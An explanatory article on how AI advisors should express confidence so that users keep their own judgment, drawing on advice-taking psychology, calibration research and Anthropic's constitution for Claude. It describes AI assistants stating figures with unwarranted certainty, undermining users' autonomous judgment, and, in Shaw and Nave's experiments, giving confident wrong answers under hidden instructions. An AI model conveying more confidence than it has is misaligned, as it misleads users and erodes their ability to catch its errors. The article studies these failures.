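# How AI advisors should present confidence so that users keep their own judgment

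## What it means to keep your own judgment when taking advice

An AI advisor is a chatbot or other program that answers questions or recommends decisions to a person who then has to act. People weigh advice partly by how sure and fluent the advisor sounds. AI systems write fluently whether or not they are right, so how an answer sounds is a poor guide to its accuracy. Research on how AI advisors should present confidence draws on the psychology of advice-taking, which measures how far people move towards an advisor's view, and on the study of forecasting, which compares stated probabilities with results. The aim is an advisor that people can use heavily without losing the ability to think a question through or notice its mistakes.

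Suppose a woman has to make an offer on an old house by Friday and wants to know what it will cost to heat. She guesses £1,800 a year, based on her current bills. She gives an AI assistant the floor area and the age of the building, and it answers that heating will cost £2,600 a year, adding two paragraphs about solid walls and boiler efficiency. It gives no range and doesn't say that the figure is approximate. The figure may be right, or it may rest on a false assumption about the house's loft insulation, and the wording would be the same either way.

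### The judge–advisor experiment

Psychologists have studied a simplified version of her situation, called the judge–advisor system, for about three decades. The "judge" makes the decision, and the "advisor", another person or a program, supplies an opinion. The judge first estimates some unknown quantity alone, such as the distance between two cities. The judge then sees the advisor's estimate and gives a second one, and is free to repeat the first estimate, adopt the advice or settle anywhere else. In *Receiving other people's advice*, respondents gave final judgments based on their initial opinions and the advice, and Yaniv (2004) inferred from their answers how they had weighted the two.

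The usual measure is the weight of advice, the share of the distance to the advice that the judge travels:

weight of advice = (final estimate − first estimate) / (advice − first estimate)

If the house buyer starts at £1,800, reads the assistant's figure of £2,600 and settles on £2,000, her weight of advice is (2,000 − 1,800) / (2,600 − 1,800) = 200 / 800 = 0.25. The weight would be 0 if she had ignored the assistant and 1 if she had adopted its figure. It is undefined when the advice equals the first estimate, and negative when someone moves away from the advice. Researchers commonly reset negative weights to zero, which hides the effect the advice had.

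An observer needs her first estimate to judge how she used the advice. If she had asked the assistant before making any guess and then written £2,600 into her budget, the observer could not tell whether she had weighed the figure or copied it.

The weight also doesn't show why someone moved toward the advice. In *Taking advice*, Harvey and Fischer (1997) gave people a low, medium or high level of training on a judgment task, then removed the feedback and offered advice. Even the experienced judges took some advice from novices, which Harvey and Fischer interpreted as a reluctance to reject offered help completely. All the judges took more advice from advisors with more experience than they had. A weight of 0.25 could therefore reflect a considered view of the advisor's skill or something closer to politeness.

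How far should she have moved? There is an exact answer under idealised conditions. Suppose that her errors and the assistant's are independent of each other and that neither leans high or low on average. Write V for the variance of each one's errors, that is, the average squared miss. The final estimate with the smallest expected squared error then gives the advice this weight:

best weight = V(user) / (V(user) + V(advisor))

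If her error variance is 3 units and the assistant's is 1, the best weight for the assistant's estimate is 3/4, which makes her final figure £2,400. The combined estimate has an error variance of 0.75 units, lower than either estimate alone. So even a much weaker judge improves the result, as long as she forms her own estimate instead of copying the assistant's.

But she can only find the weight of 3/4 if she knows how good the assistant is at this kind of question, and she couldn't learn that from the plain statement "£2,600 a year". If she assumed they were equally good and averaged their estimates, the error variance would be 1 unit, the same as if she had copied the assistant's answer.

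### Following and rejecting advice

Many questions do not allow a compromise. If the buyer asks whether the boiler will pass its next inspection, she can accept or reject the answer, and the answer can be right or wrong, so there are four possible outcomes.

| | The user follows the advice | The user rejects the advice |
|---|---|---|
| The advice is right | Appropriate reliance | Underreliance |
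| The advice is wrong | Overreliance | Appropriate reliance |

Overreliance is following wrong advice, and underreliance is rejecting right advice. Appropriate reliance means following advice when it is right and rejecting it when it is wrong. A user needs to do both, because someone can handle all the right advice perfectly without judging any of it, just by following everything, and can do the same with wrong advice by rejecting everything.

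If an assistant answers 80 of 100 yes-or-no questions correctly, a user who accepts every answer is also right on 80. This user never underrelies on the assistant but overrelies on it for all 20 wrong answers. A second user accepts 70 of the 80 right answers and rejects 15 of the 20 wrong ones, and so is right on 85. The second user is only five points more accurate but caught three quarters of the assistant's mistakes, while the first caught none. If the assistant improves to 98 right answers out of 100, the user who accepts everything scores 98, still without catching any mistakes. A test of an advisor therefore has to measure overreliance as a share of the wrong answers and underreliance as a share of the right ones.

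The labels describe outcomes, which don't always show whether the user chose sensibly. Someone who follows advice that had a 90 percent chance of being right is still counted in the overreliance cell if the advice turns out to be wrong. This luck evens out over many questions, but a single case proves little. Following advice also differs from agreeing with it. If the buyer already thought the boiler would pass, the assistant's "yes" may have changed nothing, and only a record of her first answer would show that.

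### Calibration and discrimination

To reject wrong answers and keep right ones, a user needs some signal of which are which. Stated confidence, the degree of certainty expressed with an answer in words, numbers or labels, can be that signal. It can be good or bad in two separate ways.

Calibration is how closely an advisor's stated confidence matches how often it is right. If an advisor gives a thousand answers with 70 percent confidence and about 700 of them are right, it is well calibrated at that level.

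Discrimination is how well stated confidence separates the advisor's right answers from its wrong ones. It is high when the advisor usually states more confidence in its right answers than in its wrong ones, even if its confidence is too high or too low overall.

An advisor can have good calibration without good discrimination, or the reverse. Suppose an assistant is right 80 times in 100. If it attaches "80 percent" to every answer, its calibration is perfect but it has no discrimination. The user learns that one answer in five is wrong, but not which one. If it instead attaches 99 percent to each right answer and 95 percent to each wrong one, its discrimination is perfect but its calibration is terrible, since the answers marked 95 percent are never right. A user who had studied its record could reject those answers, but a new user would take both numbers to mean "almost certain" and accept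 everything.

When someone has only a single answer to go on, calibration lets her take the stated confidence at face value, and discrimination helps her decide what to check. The house buyer got neither, because a plain statement implies the same certainty about the well-supported parts of an answer as about the guesses.

### Independent judgment

"Keeping your own judgment" is so vague that almost any product could claim to support it. The claim becomes testable when independent judgment is broken into four behaviors that an observer could check for.

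- The user can form a view without the advice. The buyer's £1,800 is such a view, and it counts even though it may be well off.
- The user rejects advice that is wrong, for instance by noticing that the figure makes no sense for a house with a newly insulated loft.
- The user is willing to say "I don't know" when nobody knows. No one can tell the buyer what gas will cost in eight years, and a precise figure for that year's bill ought to make her more suspicious.
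- The user can do the task later without help. After a few such conversations she could estimate the running costs of the next house herself, or at least could still do it as well as before she started asking.

A person can follow good advice every time and still lose the habits and skills that make up her own judgment. Suppose an assistant correctly answers every question its user asks for a year. She stops making a first guess because it is wasted effort. She never sees a wrong answer, so she gets no practice in spotting one and has no reason to look. She always gets an answer, so she stops considering that some questions have none. She also gets no practice in working out answers herself. By the ordinary measures she still does perfectly, because her decisions are correct and she neither overrelies nor underrelies on the assistant. The loss becomes visible only when something changes,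 such as when she asks a question outside the assistant's competence or has to manage alone. Experiments would have to determine whether real users decline in this way, and how fast. The argument shows only that good results with the advisor present cannot rule it out.

For *Disempowerment patterns in real-world AI usage* (2026), Anthropic analysed 1.5 million conversations with its AI model, Claude, to find how often AI undermines users' autonomous judgment about their beliefs, values or actions. It reported that the potential for this appears to be increasing. Conversation logs can show a user handing over a decision, but they are limited evidence because they rarely include the user's private first estimate and never include a later attempt without the assistant.

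Not all dependence is bad. Few people could check their doctor's reasoning, and most are better off not trying to work out medicine for themselves. In *Claude's Constitution*, which sets out Anthropic's intentions for Claude's values and behaviour, Askell, Carlsmith and colleagues (2026) compare reliance on AI with reliance on a good doctor, an encyclopedia or a domain expert. They hold that such reliance can be healthy if the source is reliable and people's trust is sensitive to that reliability. The user of the perfect assistant meets only the first condition, because she would have trusted it just as much if it had become worse.

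They also propose testing individual cases by asking whether the person would endorse the reliance on reflection. Someone who asks for a piece of code may not want to learn to write it, and then loses nothing of value by relying on the AI. Someone who has said they want to improve might not endorse that reliance. So the fourth part of independent judgment, later performance without help, deserves protection in some conversations but would be a nuisance in others. The second part, the ability to reject wrong advice, is harder to waive because users who lack it are vulnerable to the advisor's errors whatever their goals are.

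### Autonomy and vagueness in Claude's constitution

Anthropic's constitution for Claude helps define the aim of an advisor because it makes two demands that conflict with each other. *Claude's new constitution* (2026), Anthropic's announcement of 22 January, describes the text as a crucial part of how the company trains its models. The web edition, *Claude’s Constitution*, has nearly the same preface as the January document. The constitution is evidence of what Anthropic wants, but the preface acknowledges that the model's behaviour may fall short of it. OpenAI's comparable document, the Model Spec, also has guidance on expressing uncertainty.

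An AI advisor should first protect the user's "epistemic autonomy", roughly the ability to reach beliefs through one's own reasoning. Askell and colleagues want the model to offer balanced perspectives where relevant, to be wary of promoting its own views, and to foster "independent thinking over reliance on Claude". This is partly because a model talks with a very large number of people, so nudging them towards an opinion could make a whole society's views more alike, whereas one person nudging friends has a small effect.

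The second demand rules out meeting the first by never taking a position, which would be the easiest way to avoid pushing users toward a view. Askell and colleagues class "deliberately vague or non-committal answers" as "epistemic cowardice" and a breach of honesty when they are given to avoid controversy or placate people. They want the model to disagree with experts when it has good reason to. They also reject "hedge-everything, refuse-if-in-doubt" help and warn against excessive caveats. They add that protecting autonomy does not stop the model from sharing its views or calling a claim false.

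Each demand is easy to satisfy alone. If the assistant had told the house buyer that heating costs depend on many factors and that she should consult a professional, she would have kept her own judgment but learned nothing useful. Its actual answer, "£2,600 a year", was definite but made it easy for her to stop thinking. The constitution reconciles the two demands through calibration. It says the model should acknowledge uncertainty when relevant and avoid conveying a belief "with more or less confidence than it actually has". The assistant might have told the buyer that heating would cost about £2,600 a year if the loft has no insulation and nearer £2,000 if it has, and advised her to look in the loft before Friday. She would then have had definite figures and known where they could be wrong and how to check.

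Even so, a well-calibrated answer doesn't ensure that the user exercises the four parts of independent judgment. She may read the answer before making her own guess, skip over the "if", or take "about" as mere politeness. She may also come back with the same question about every house she views.

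## When people give advice too much or too little weight

The house buyer could stick too closely to her own £1,800 or give it up too readily for the assistant's figure. Which mistake she is making depends on how large her errors and the assistant's tend to be, and on whether they tend to err in the same direction.

### The best weight and the effect of shared errors

Let T be the true value. The user estimates T + u and the advisor estimates T + a, where u and a are errors that average out to zero. If the user gives the advice a weight of w, her final estimate misses by (1 − w)u + wa. When the two errors are independent, the average squared miss is

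mean squared error = (1 − w)² × V(user) + w² × V(advisor)

Raising w shrinks the first term and enlarges the second. The sum is smallest where its derivative with respect to w is zero, which happens when (1 − w) × V(user) = w × V(advisor). Solving for w gives the rule stated earlier, w = V(user) / (V(user) + V(advisor)).

Suppose the standard deviation of errors is 20 for the user and 10 for the advisor. The variances are then 400 and 100, so the best weight on the advisor's estimate is 400/500 = 0.8, which gives a mean squared error of 0.04 × 400 + 0.64 × 100 = 80. Copying the advisor gives 100, and ignoring the advisor gives 400. Weighting the two estimates equally gives 125, which is worse than copying, although it would be best if both were equally accurate. The user doesn't need to use exactly 0.8, because any weight between 0.6 and 1 gives a smaller error than copying.

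Now suppose that the errors have a correlation of 0.5, perhaps because the user and the advisor both learned from the same misleading sources. The formula gains a third term, 2w(1 − w)C, where C is the covariance of the errors, here 0.5 × 20 × 10 = 100. The best weight becomes

best weight = (V(user) − C) / (V(user) + V(advisor) − 2C) = 300 / 300 = 1

The user's own estimate is just as accurate as before, but it now adds nothing to the advisor's. She can do no better than copy the advisor, and the error goes back up to 100.

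Two equally accurate people whose errors had the same correlation would still gain by averaging. When one is more accurate, the weaker estimate stops helping once the correlation reaches the smaller standard deviation divided by the larger. The better the advisor is, the lower this threshold becomes. If the advisor's standard deviation is 2 and the user's is 20, a correlation of 0.1 is enough. A user who reads the AI's answer before thinking about the question may no longer have an independent estimate, and so may have nothing useful to add.

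People and their advisors can also share a tendency to guess too high or too low. Løhre and Halkjelsvik (2024), in *Advice taking when the stakes are high*, studied a Norwegian television game in which contestants estimate odd quantities, such as how many metres a cow walks in 24 hours. Contestants could ask friends and family, celebrities, or the average viewer in their hometown. On 117 of 147 questions, the contestant and the advisor erred in the same direction. Always averaging the two estimates would have produced a typical error of 21 percent of the answer scale, compared with 22 percent for ignoring the advice.

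### Egocentric discounting

Most experiments find that people adjust their estimates towards advice less than they should. *A meta-analysis of the weight of advice in decision-making* (Bailey, Leon and colleagues, 2022) combined 346 effect sizes from 129 datasets with 17,296 participants. On average, people moved 39 percent of the way from their initial estimate to the advice. They moved 32 percent when the description of the advisor suggested low quality, 37 percent when it was neutral and 48 percent when it suggested high quality. Age, gender and the individualism of the participants' culture made no detectable difference. The published studies showed signs of a bias towards larger shifts, so the true average may be somewhat lower.

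Psychologists call this tendency egocentric discounting. People give their own estimate more weight than someone else's, even without evidence that their own is better. If judge and advisor are equally good and make independent errors, the best weight for the advice is 0.5, so 37 percent for an unknown peer is too low. The shortfall is worse with a strong advisor. In the example above, a user who gave the better advisor a weight of 0.48 would have a mean squared error of 131, compared with 80 at the best weight.

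People may give advice too little weight because they know their own reasons and can't see the advisor's. Yaniv and Milyavsky, in *Using Advice from Multiple Sources to Revise and Improve Judgments*, found that people also give advice less weight the further it is from their own opinion. They asked 170 students for the dates of 24 historical events and then showed them two, four or eight estimates from other students. Seeing these estimates made the students more accurate, but they heavily discounted the ones furthest from their own. They would have done better to discount the ones furthest from the group's consensus. This habit does the most harm to users whose first guess is badly wrong, because good advice will be far from that guess.

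On a rival view, discounting advice is a sensible defence. Everyday advice may be careless, self-interested or badly explained, and people bring that experience into the laboratory. Jaquiery tested the idea with simulations in *Sensitivity of advice-taking to context*, a chapter of an Oxford thesis. Each of 1,000 simulated agents made 60 decisions by combining its own estimate with another agent's advice, and an inherited trait set how much weight the advice got. More accurate agents had more offspring, over 100 generations. Discounting evolved both when a small share of the advice was deliberately misleading and when advice was noisier than the agent's own estimate.

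Discounting also evolved in a third version of the simulation, in which every agent was honest and equally able. Half the agents exaggerated their confidence when giving advice, and each agent interpreted advice as if the advisor shared its own habit. These misreadings alone were enough to make discounting advice worthwhile. This version is the most relevant to AI advisors, because a user who doesn't know what an assistant means by "very likely" has the same problem. But a simulation can only show that discounting would help under its assumptions, not that this is why people do it.

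Experiments show that people give advice less weight when the advisor may have a motive to mislead them. In Jaquiery's *Behavioural responses to advice contexts*, participants received advice on historical dates from two advisors. They were told that one always tried to help and the other sometimes misled, though the same procedure generated both advisors' advice. Even when participants rated the advice honest, they gave it a weight of 0.67 if it came from the first advisor and 0.48 if it came from the second. Only 17 people remained after exclusions, but an earlier study with the same design gave the same result. In Watson and Morgan's *Can epistemic vigilance explain the underuse of social information?* (2024), pairs of players answered the same questions online. When the payments put them in competition, players gave less honest advice and were less influenced by information from each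 other.

Even if discounting advice is a defence, it makes people's judgments less accurate when advisors are honest and competent, as they are in most experiments. The defence theory also may not fully explain discounting. The review *Social information use and social information waste* counted 45 studies in which people underused what others told them and four in which they overused it, and concluded that no single explanation fully fits.

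### Keeping, copying and blending

An average weight of 0.39 corresponds to moving about two fifths of the way toward the advice, but individual responses often differ from this average. In the laboratory studies that Løhre and Halkjelsvik cite for comparison, participants kept their first estimate between 25 and 60 percent of the time and fully adopted the advice between 2 and 13 percent of the time. Himmelstein (2022) reanalysed several datasets, including one on algorithmic advice, and found that the weights clustered in three peaks.

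A larger analysis gives compromise a bigger role. *When and Why Advice-Taking Strategies Differ* (Helmer, Ventura and colleagues) examined more than 100,000 observations from 49 studies and found that compromise was the most common response overall and full adoption was fairly rare. Results varied widely between studies, and in some, people declined advice more often than they compromised. The disagreement is partly about definitions, because this paper counts any weight on advice strictly between 0 and 1 as a compromise, even when people barely change their estimates.

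The distinction matters because two groups with the same average weight can have very different errors. With the earlier standard deviations of 20 for the user and 10 for the advisor, the mean squared error is 164 if everyone blends at a weight of 0.39. If 39 percent of people copy the advisor and the rest ignore it, the average weight is the same but the mean squared error is 283. This assumes people choose blindly. Choosing can work well when one party is much more accurate and the user can tell which from some signal of the advisor's reliability. Anyone evaluating an AI advisor should therefore look at the whole distribution of weights.

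### Aversion to algorithms and preference for them

Much of the evidence on discounting comes from human advisors, but some studies have tested algorithms. *Algorithm aversion* (Dietvorst, Simmons and Massey, 2015) found that people often avoid an algorithm after seeing it make mistakes. *Algorithm appreciation* (Logg, Minson and Moore, 2019) found that people gave more weight to advice from an algorithm than to advice from a person. These findings are compatible, because a user may prefer the algorithm at first and abandon it after a visible error. Abandoning it can be a mistake, since one error is little evidence of how often the algorithm is wrong or whether the alternative is better.

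The type of task also matters. Jackson Lu and colleagues proposed in *AI aversion or appreciation?* (2025) that people prefer AI only when they think it is more capable than humans and the task needs no personalisation, and otherwise prefer a human. Their meta-analysis of more than 160 studies, with over 80,000 participants, fitted this pattern. MIT Sloan gives forecasting a product's sales and dating a painting as examples of tasks on which people tend to prefer AI. By this account, the house buyer might trust an assistant's heating estimate but want a person's view on whether the house would suit her family.

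Zehnle, Hildebrand and Valenzuela (2025) analysed 440 effect sizes from 76,142 participants and found that consumers were slightly averse to AI on average, by about a fifth of a standard deviation. They argue that this aversion varies strongly with context, is changing fast and is often an artefact of how researchers study it. Stating a preference also differs from giving weight to advice. Someone may tell a researcher that they would rather ask a human and still accept a chatbot's answer.

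### What happens when the AI is wrong

Shaw and Nave (2026), in *Thinking—Fast, Slow, and Artificial*, tested how people respond when a chatbot's answer is wrong. Their three experiments had 1,372 participants and used seven puzzles from the Cognitive Reflection Test, in which an appealing but wrong answer comes to mind quickly. In the best-known puzzle of this type, a bat and a ball cost $1.10 together, and the bat costs a dollar more than the ball. Most people think of 10 cents for the ball, but it costs 5 cents.

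Participants could consult an AI assistant, GPT-4o, inside the survey and were free to reject its answers. Hidden instructions made it give the correct answer on some randomly chosen puzzles and the appealing wrong answer on the others, with a short, confident justification either way. A control group in the first experiment had no AI. In the other two experiments, every participant answered one randomly placed puzzle without it.

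In the first experiment, 359 people worked on puzzles in a laboratory. Those with access to an AI chat opened it on slightly more than half the puzzles. When they did, they followed its advice 92.7 percent of the time if it was right and 79.8 percent of the time if it was wrong. The table gives the percentage of correct answers in the first and third experiments. Its AI columns include puzzles on which participants never opened the chat.

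| Experiment | Without AI | AI right | AI wrong |
|---|---|---|---|
| First | 45.8 | 71.0 | 31.5 |
| Third, no payment for accuracy or feedback | 42.4 | 68.5 | 30.7 |
| Third, with payment and feedback | 64.2 | 81.0 | 45.5 |

Shaw and Nave call this pattern "cognitive surrender", meaning that people adopt the AI's answer with little scrutiny. The 79.8 percent figure somewhat overstates the AI's influence, because participants gave no first answer and the AI's wrong answer was the one people tend to give on these puzzles. Some of those who followed it would have made the same mistake alone. The fall in accuracy from 45.8 to 31.5 percent is better evidence of harm, because it compares people who had the AI with people who did not. The AI's errors also closely matched the users' own, so a user's intuition would often have seemed to confirm the wrong answer.

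Access to the AI also made people more confident. In the first experiment, average confidence was 77.0 percent with the AI and 65.3 percent without it, although the AI was wrong about half the time. People who received more wrong answers were not reliably less confident. In the third experiment, people rated their confidence after every puzzle, and their average ratings did not differ reliably between puzzles the AI got right and those it got wrong. People were still correct more often when they felt more confident.

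In the second experiment, 228 of the 485 participants had a 30-second limit per puzzle. On the puzzle without AI, accuracy was 32.6 percent with the limit and 46.9 percent without it. Among participants who used the chat at least twice, the limit reduced accuracy from 80.0 to 71.3 percent when the AI was right and from 20.4 to 12.1 percent when it was wrong. Hurried people therefore did much better with correct AI advice than without AI, and much worse with wrong advice. The limit did not clearly change how well people distinguished right advice from wrong when deciding what to follow.

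In the third experiment, some of the 450 participants earned 20 cents and a lottery entry for each correct answer and learned immediately whether they had been right. When they consulted the AI and it was wrong, they rejected its answer 42.3 percent of the time, compared with 20.0 percent in the group without payment or feedback. They also followed the AI's correct answers slightly more often, so they were more selective, not just more suspicious. Because the same participants received both payment and feedback, the effects of the two can't be separated.

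That improvement needs careful interpretation, because payment and feedback also made people much better at solving the puzzles alone. A wrong AI left accuracy about 19 points below the unaided level with payment and feedback, and about 12 points below without them. The difference between these gaps is uncertain because the unaided figures rest on one puzzle per person, but there is no sign that payment and feedback protected people from the harm.

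Across all three experiments, the AI's errors did more harm to people who trusted AI more. They did less harm to people who reported enjoying effortful thought or who scored higher on a short test of fluid intelligence, which is roughly the ability to solve unfamiliar problems. These correlations don't establish that lowering someone's trust would improve their judgment. It might just make them reject more correct answers.

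Shaw and Nave also stress that surrender "is not inherently irrational", because deferring to a statistically better system may be the best policy. Figures from their first experiment support this, since they imply that access to the assistant would raise the average score if it was right on more than about 36 percent of the puzzles. Current assistants do far better than that on such questions, and participants who knew this had good reason to expect correct answers. The researchers made errors unusually common to see whether people would catch them, so the experiments don't show how often surrender harms people in ordinary use. They also covered only one type of puzzle and a single session.

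These results are compatible with the older finding that people adjust their estimates too little in response to advice. In a standard judge–advisor experiment, participants must commit to an estimate before seeing the advice, so they have an answer to defend. Shaw and Nave's participants could open the chat with no answer in mind, as most chatbot users can.

### Conditions that predict each error

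People who are confident in their own answer take less advice. They underuse good advice when that confidence is misplaced, while people who doubt themselves too much risk following bad advice. Løhre and Halkjelsvik report that contestants in the game show gave advice less weight after a run of wins on their own estimates, although comparisons between contestants showed no such effect. The timing of a user's confidence matters for an AI advisor because doubts she had before asking may be gone once she has read an answer.

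Bailey and colleagues cite earlier findings that people take more advice when a decision is hard or they know little about the subject. In their own data, when people knew nothing special about the advisor, they moved their estimates 55 percent of the way toward the advice on subjective or uncertain quantities and 35 percent on objective ones. Relying more on an advisor for hard questions makes sense if the advisor can answer them better than the user can. It becomes overreliance when the question is hard for everyone, such as what gas will cost in eight years. On easy questions, the more likely mistake is ignoring a correction.

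In Bailey and colleagues' combined analysis, only the advisor's perceived quality predicted how much weight people gave advice independently of the other factors. People will therefore give advice too much or too little weight when they misjudge how good the advisor is. Reputation, a label or confident wording can change how good an advisor seems without changing its accuracy. For example, users may underuse a recently improved assistant because its predecessor had a poor reputation, or trust one too much on local property law because it is excellent at programming.

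Higher stakes may make people ask for advice more often without making them any better at judging it. Contestants on the Norwegian show could win up to about $10,000, and they gave advice an average weight of 0.58, well above the laboratory norm. But they had also chosen to ask for it, faced strange questions and were on television, any of which might explain the difference. They saved most of their requests for the later, more valuable rounds, yet in the final round the sum at stake had no measurable relation to how far they moved toward the advice. In Shaw and Nave's third experiment, the people who became more selective had money at stake, but they also learned after each answer whether it was right, which chatbot users seldom do.

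## What confident and fluent answers do to users

The house buyer has no record of the assistant's past estimates, so she has to judge it by how sure its answer sounds, how smoothly the answer reads and how much it explains. These features affect how much of the answer she believes. The answer can also change how sure she feels about her own judgment, even on later questions she answers alone.

### The confidence heuristic

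In *Intuitive evaluation of likelihood judgment producers*, Price and Stone (2004) asked college students to compare two fictional financial advisors who estimated the chance that various stocks would rise. One was reasonably well calibrated and the other was overconfident. According to *Cheap talk and credibility* (Sah, Moore and MacCoun, 2013), the two always predicted the same direction, but the overconfident advisor made each probability 15 points more extreme, so that a 65 percent chance of a rise became 80 percent. Both were right about the direction on 18 of 24 predictions. The students still tended to prefer the overconfident advisor in all three experiments. Price and Stone attributed this to a confidence heuristic, the assumption that a more confident advisor knows more and is right more often.

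People may prefer overconfident advisors partly because they judge predictions one at a time. Suppose a stock has a 65 percent chance of rising, and one advisor says 80 percent while another says 65 percent. Whenever the stock rises, the first advisor's forecast was closer to the outcome. Someone who counts these wins will favour the overconfident advisor, who is closer 65 percent of the time. But when the stock falls, that advisor is further off, and their average squared error is 0.25, compared with 0.23 for the moderate advisor.

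The heuristic works well when confidence tracks accuracy. Suppose the buyer's error variance is 400 and the assistant sounds sure in half its answers. If the assistant's error variance is 100 when it sounds sure and 900 when it doesn't, the best weights for its advice are 0.80 and 0.31. Using them gives her a mean squared error of 178, compared with 222 if she ignores the wording and gives every answer a weight of 0.44. But if the wording is unrelated to accuracy and the assistant's error variance is always 500, the same two weights give her a mean squared error of 288, compared with 222 if she uses 0.44 throughout.

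### Confidence after visible errors

Confidence can backfire once people see that it was misplaced. In 2007 and 2008, Tenney and colleagues presented people with hypothetical eyewitness testimony. According to Sah and colleagues, errors badly damaged the credibility of confident witnesses and damaged that of hesitant witnesses less. Tenney and colleagues proposed that people assume an advisor's confidence matches their accuracy until they see evidence that it doesn't.

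Sah and colleagues tested this idea on advice. They asked 184 people, mostly students, to estimate the weights of ten strangers from head-and-shoulders photographs, with prizes for accuracy. Participants spread their probability over 14 ten-pound ranges, saw one range from an advisor, and then revised their estimate. Each participant had one of four fictional advisors, who was either confident (95 percent on average) or unsure (30 percent), and either right or wrong on the first five photographs. Participants learned the true weight after each of those five.

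Participants rated confident advisors as slightly more credible than unsure ones when the advisors were right (4.00 vs. 3.67), but less credible when they were wrong (2.23 vs. 2.84). The weight of advice was higher for accurate advisors (0.84) than for inaccurate ones (0.54), and confidence had no reliable effect on it.

A second experiment, with 377 people, varied whether participants learned how accurate the advisor had been on each photograph. Some were told automatically, some were never told, and others could give up one lottery ticket per photograph to find out. Each photograph could earn them at most two tickets. The table shows the average weight of advice.

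| Feedback on the advisor's accuracy | Confident advisor | Unsure advisor |
|---|---|---|
| Free | 0.72 | 0.63 |
| For a fee | 0.77 | 0.54 |
| None | 0.93 | 0.60 |

The difference between confident and unsure advisors was statistically reliable only when feedback cost something or was absent. Without feedback, participants gave wrong advice as much weight as right advice.

An advisor's confidence also discouraged people from checking. When people could buy feedback, 53 percent of those with an unsure advisor did so at least once, compared with 35 percent of those with a confident one. Chatbot users usually face a similar choice, because they can check an answer but it takes time. A confident wrong answer is more likely to persuade them, and they are less likely to find the error.

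These experiments also made errors easier to notice than they would be with a good AI, since the inaccurate advisors were wrong five times in a row. If an assistant is right 95 percent of the time, a user who finds out whether five of its answers were right has a 77 percent chance of seeing no error. In that case, she would have no reason to question its confidence, even if it had sounded completely certain every time.

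### Uncertain advice from a confident advisor

In *Do People Inherently Dislike Uncertain Advice?*, Gaertig and Simmons (2018) separated how confident an advisor seems from how uncertain the advice is. An advisor who says "I'm not sure, but they'll win" seems unconfident but gives certain advice, while one who says "They have a 70 percent chance of winning" gives uncertain advice and can do so with complete confidence. A developer who misses this distinction might conclude that users want certainty and that an assistant should supply it.

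Across 11 studies, 4,806 participants received advice, forecast an uncertain event, and then rated the advice or chose between two advisors. They thought less of advisors who said they were "not sure", but they did not dislike advisors who gave ranges or numerical probabilities, or who called one outcome more likely than another. When choosing between two advisors, they more often picked the one who gave uncertain advice.

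Some expressions of uncertainty were unpopular. Chicago Booth's *Why Uncertain Advice Might Be Better Than Overconfidence* reports that people disliked it when an advisor who seemed confident added "probably". According to INSEAD Knowledge, people also preferred probabilities such as 73 or 85 percent to ones close to 50 percent. This puts an honest advisor at a disadvantage when the true probability is close to 50 percent.

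People might like uncertain advice and still not follow it, so Gaertig and Simmons (2023), in *Are People More or Less Likely to Follow Advice*, measured what people did with advice in 12 studies with 17,615 participants. People predicted sports results, Covid-19 deaths or the preferences of other survey respondents, and could earn money for accuracy. They then saw a best guess from a statistical model or a human advisor, with or without a range. For example, one piece of advice was that two football teams had a 75 percent chance of scoring between 30 and 60 points in total, with a best guess of 45. In 11 of the 12 studies, people followed the best guess more when it came with a range, although the difference was not always significant.

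Gaertig and Simmons suggest two reasons. A range may make an advisor more credible to people who know that the future is uncertain. It also lets people test their own estimate. If the house buyer has guessed £1,800 and reads that heating will cost between £2,200 and £3,000, she can see that her guess is below the range.

So an advisor can be open about uncertainty without losing influence. But developers can't count on giving a range to make users more cautious. The effect did not depend on the quality of the advice, so a range can make poor advice more persuasive too.

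Most of these tasks were forecasts, where certainty is obviously impossible. People may react differently when they think someone could look up the answer. Rude (2023) predicted that people would find ranges more credible than single figures for random outcomes, but less credible for knowable facts. Many questions people ask an AI assistant are about knowable facts.

### Fluency and length

Psychologists call the ease with which a person takes in information processing fluency. People tend to treat that ease as a sign of truth. They are more likely to believe a statement if they have encountered it before or if it appears in clear, high-contrast type, although neither affects whether it is correct.

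Fluent writing is some evidence of understanding when the author is human. Someone who doesn't understand boiler efficiency will usually struggle to write two orderly paragraphs about it, so a muddled explanation is a useful warning. Readers don't get that warning from a language model's answer.

Unlike fluent wording, length makes an answer take more effort to read. In 1984 Petty and Cacioppo found that people with little personal stake in an issue responded to the number of arguments for a position, while people with more at stake paid closer attention to the quality of the arguments. A long answer may therefore be most convincing to readers who only skim it.

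### Model confidence and user belief

A language model assigns probabilities to the words it might produce next, and researchers can turn these into a measure of its confidence. Chatbot users normally see only the text. In *What Large Language Models Know and What People Think They Know*, Steyvers, Tejeda and colleagues (2024) measured how much users' confidence in an answer differs from the model's. For multiple-choice questions, they measured the model's confidence as the probability it gave to its chosen letter relative to the other options. For trivia questions, they asked the model whether its answer was true or false and used the probability it gave to "true".

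In the first experiment, 122 people in the United States each saw 40 multiple-choice questions. For each question, they read an explanation that GPT-3.5, PaLM 2 or GPT-4o had written for its answer, then estimated the probability that the answer was correct. Most participants knew little about the academic and professional subjects covered, so they had to rely mainly on the explanations.

Steyvers and colleagues measured calibration by sorting the answers into bands according to how much confidence they received, and comparing confidence with accuracy in each band:

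calibration error = sum over all bands of (share of answers in the band) × |average confidence − accuracy|

Suppose a user gives 60 answers a 90 percent chance of being right, and 36 are right. She gives the other 40 a 60 percent chance, and 20 are right. Her calibration error is 0.6 × 0.3 + 0.4 × 0.1 = 0.22.

They measured discrimination by the area under the curve (AUC), which is the chance that a randomly chosen right answer received more confidence than a randomly chosen wrong one. Guessing gives 0.5 and perfect separation gives 1. The last column of the table comes from a second experiment that varied the wording.

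| Model and measure | Model's own confidence | Users' belief, ordinary explanations | Users' belief, wording matched to model confidence |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5, calibration error | 0.104 | 0.264 | 0.150 |
| PaLM 2, calibration error | 0.154 | 0.291 | 0.225 |
| GPT-4o, calibration error | 0.141 | 0.165 | 0.111 |
| GPT-3.5, AUC | 0.751 | 0.589 | 0.694 |
| PaLM 2, AUC | 0.746 | 0.602 | 0.652 |
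| GPT-4o, AUC | 0.781 | 0.593 | 0.689 |

Users who read the models' ordinary explanations were only slightly better than chance at telling right answers from wrong ones. The models' internal probabilities distinguished them much better, but the explanations did not reflect this. On the multiple-choice questions, users also greatly overestimated how often the models were right.

The size of that overestimate partly reflects the choice of questions. The researchers picked questions from across the whole range of model confidence, so more of them were hard than usual. GPT-4o correctly answered 85 percent of a larger sample of trivia questions but only 63 percent of the ones participants saw. A participant who expected its usual success rate would have looked overconfident. The poor discrimination is harder to explain this way, because it depends on whether participants believed right answers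 more than wrong ones.

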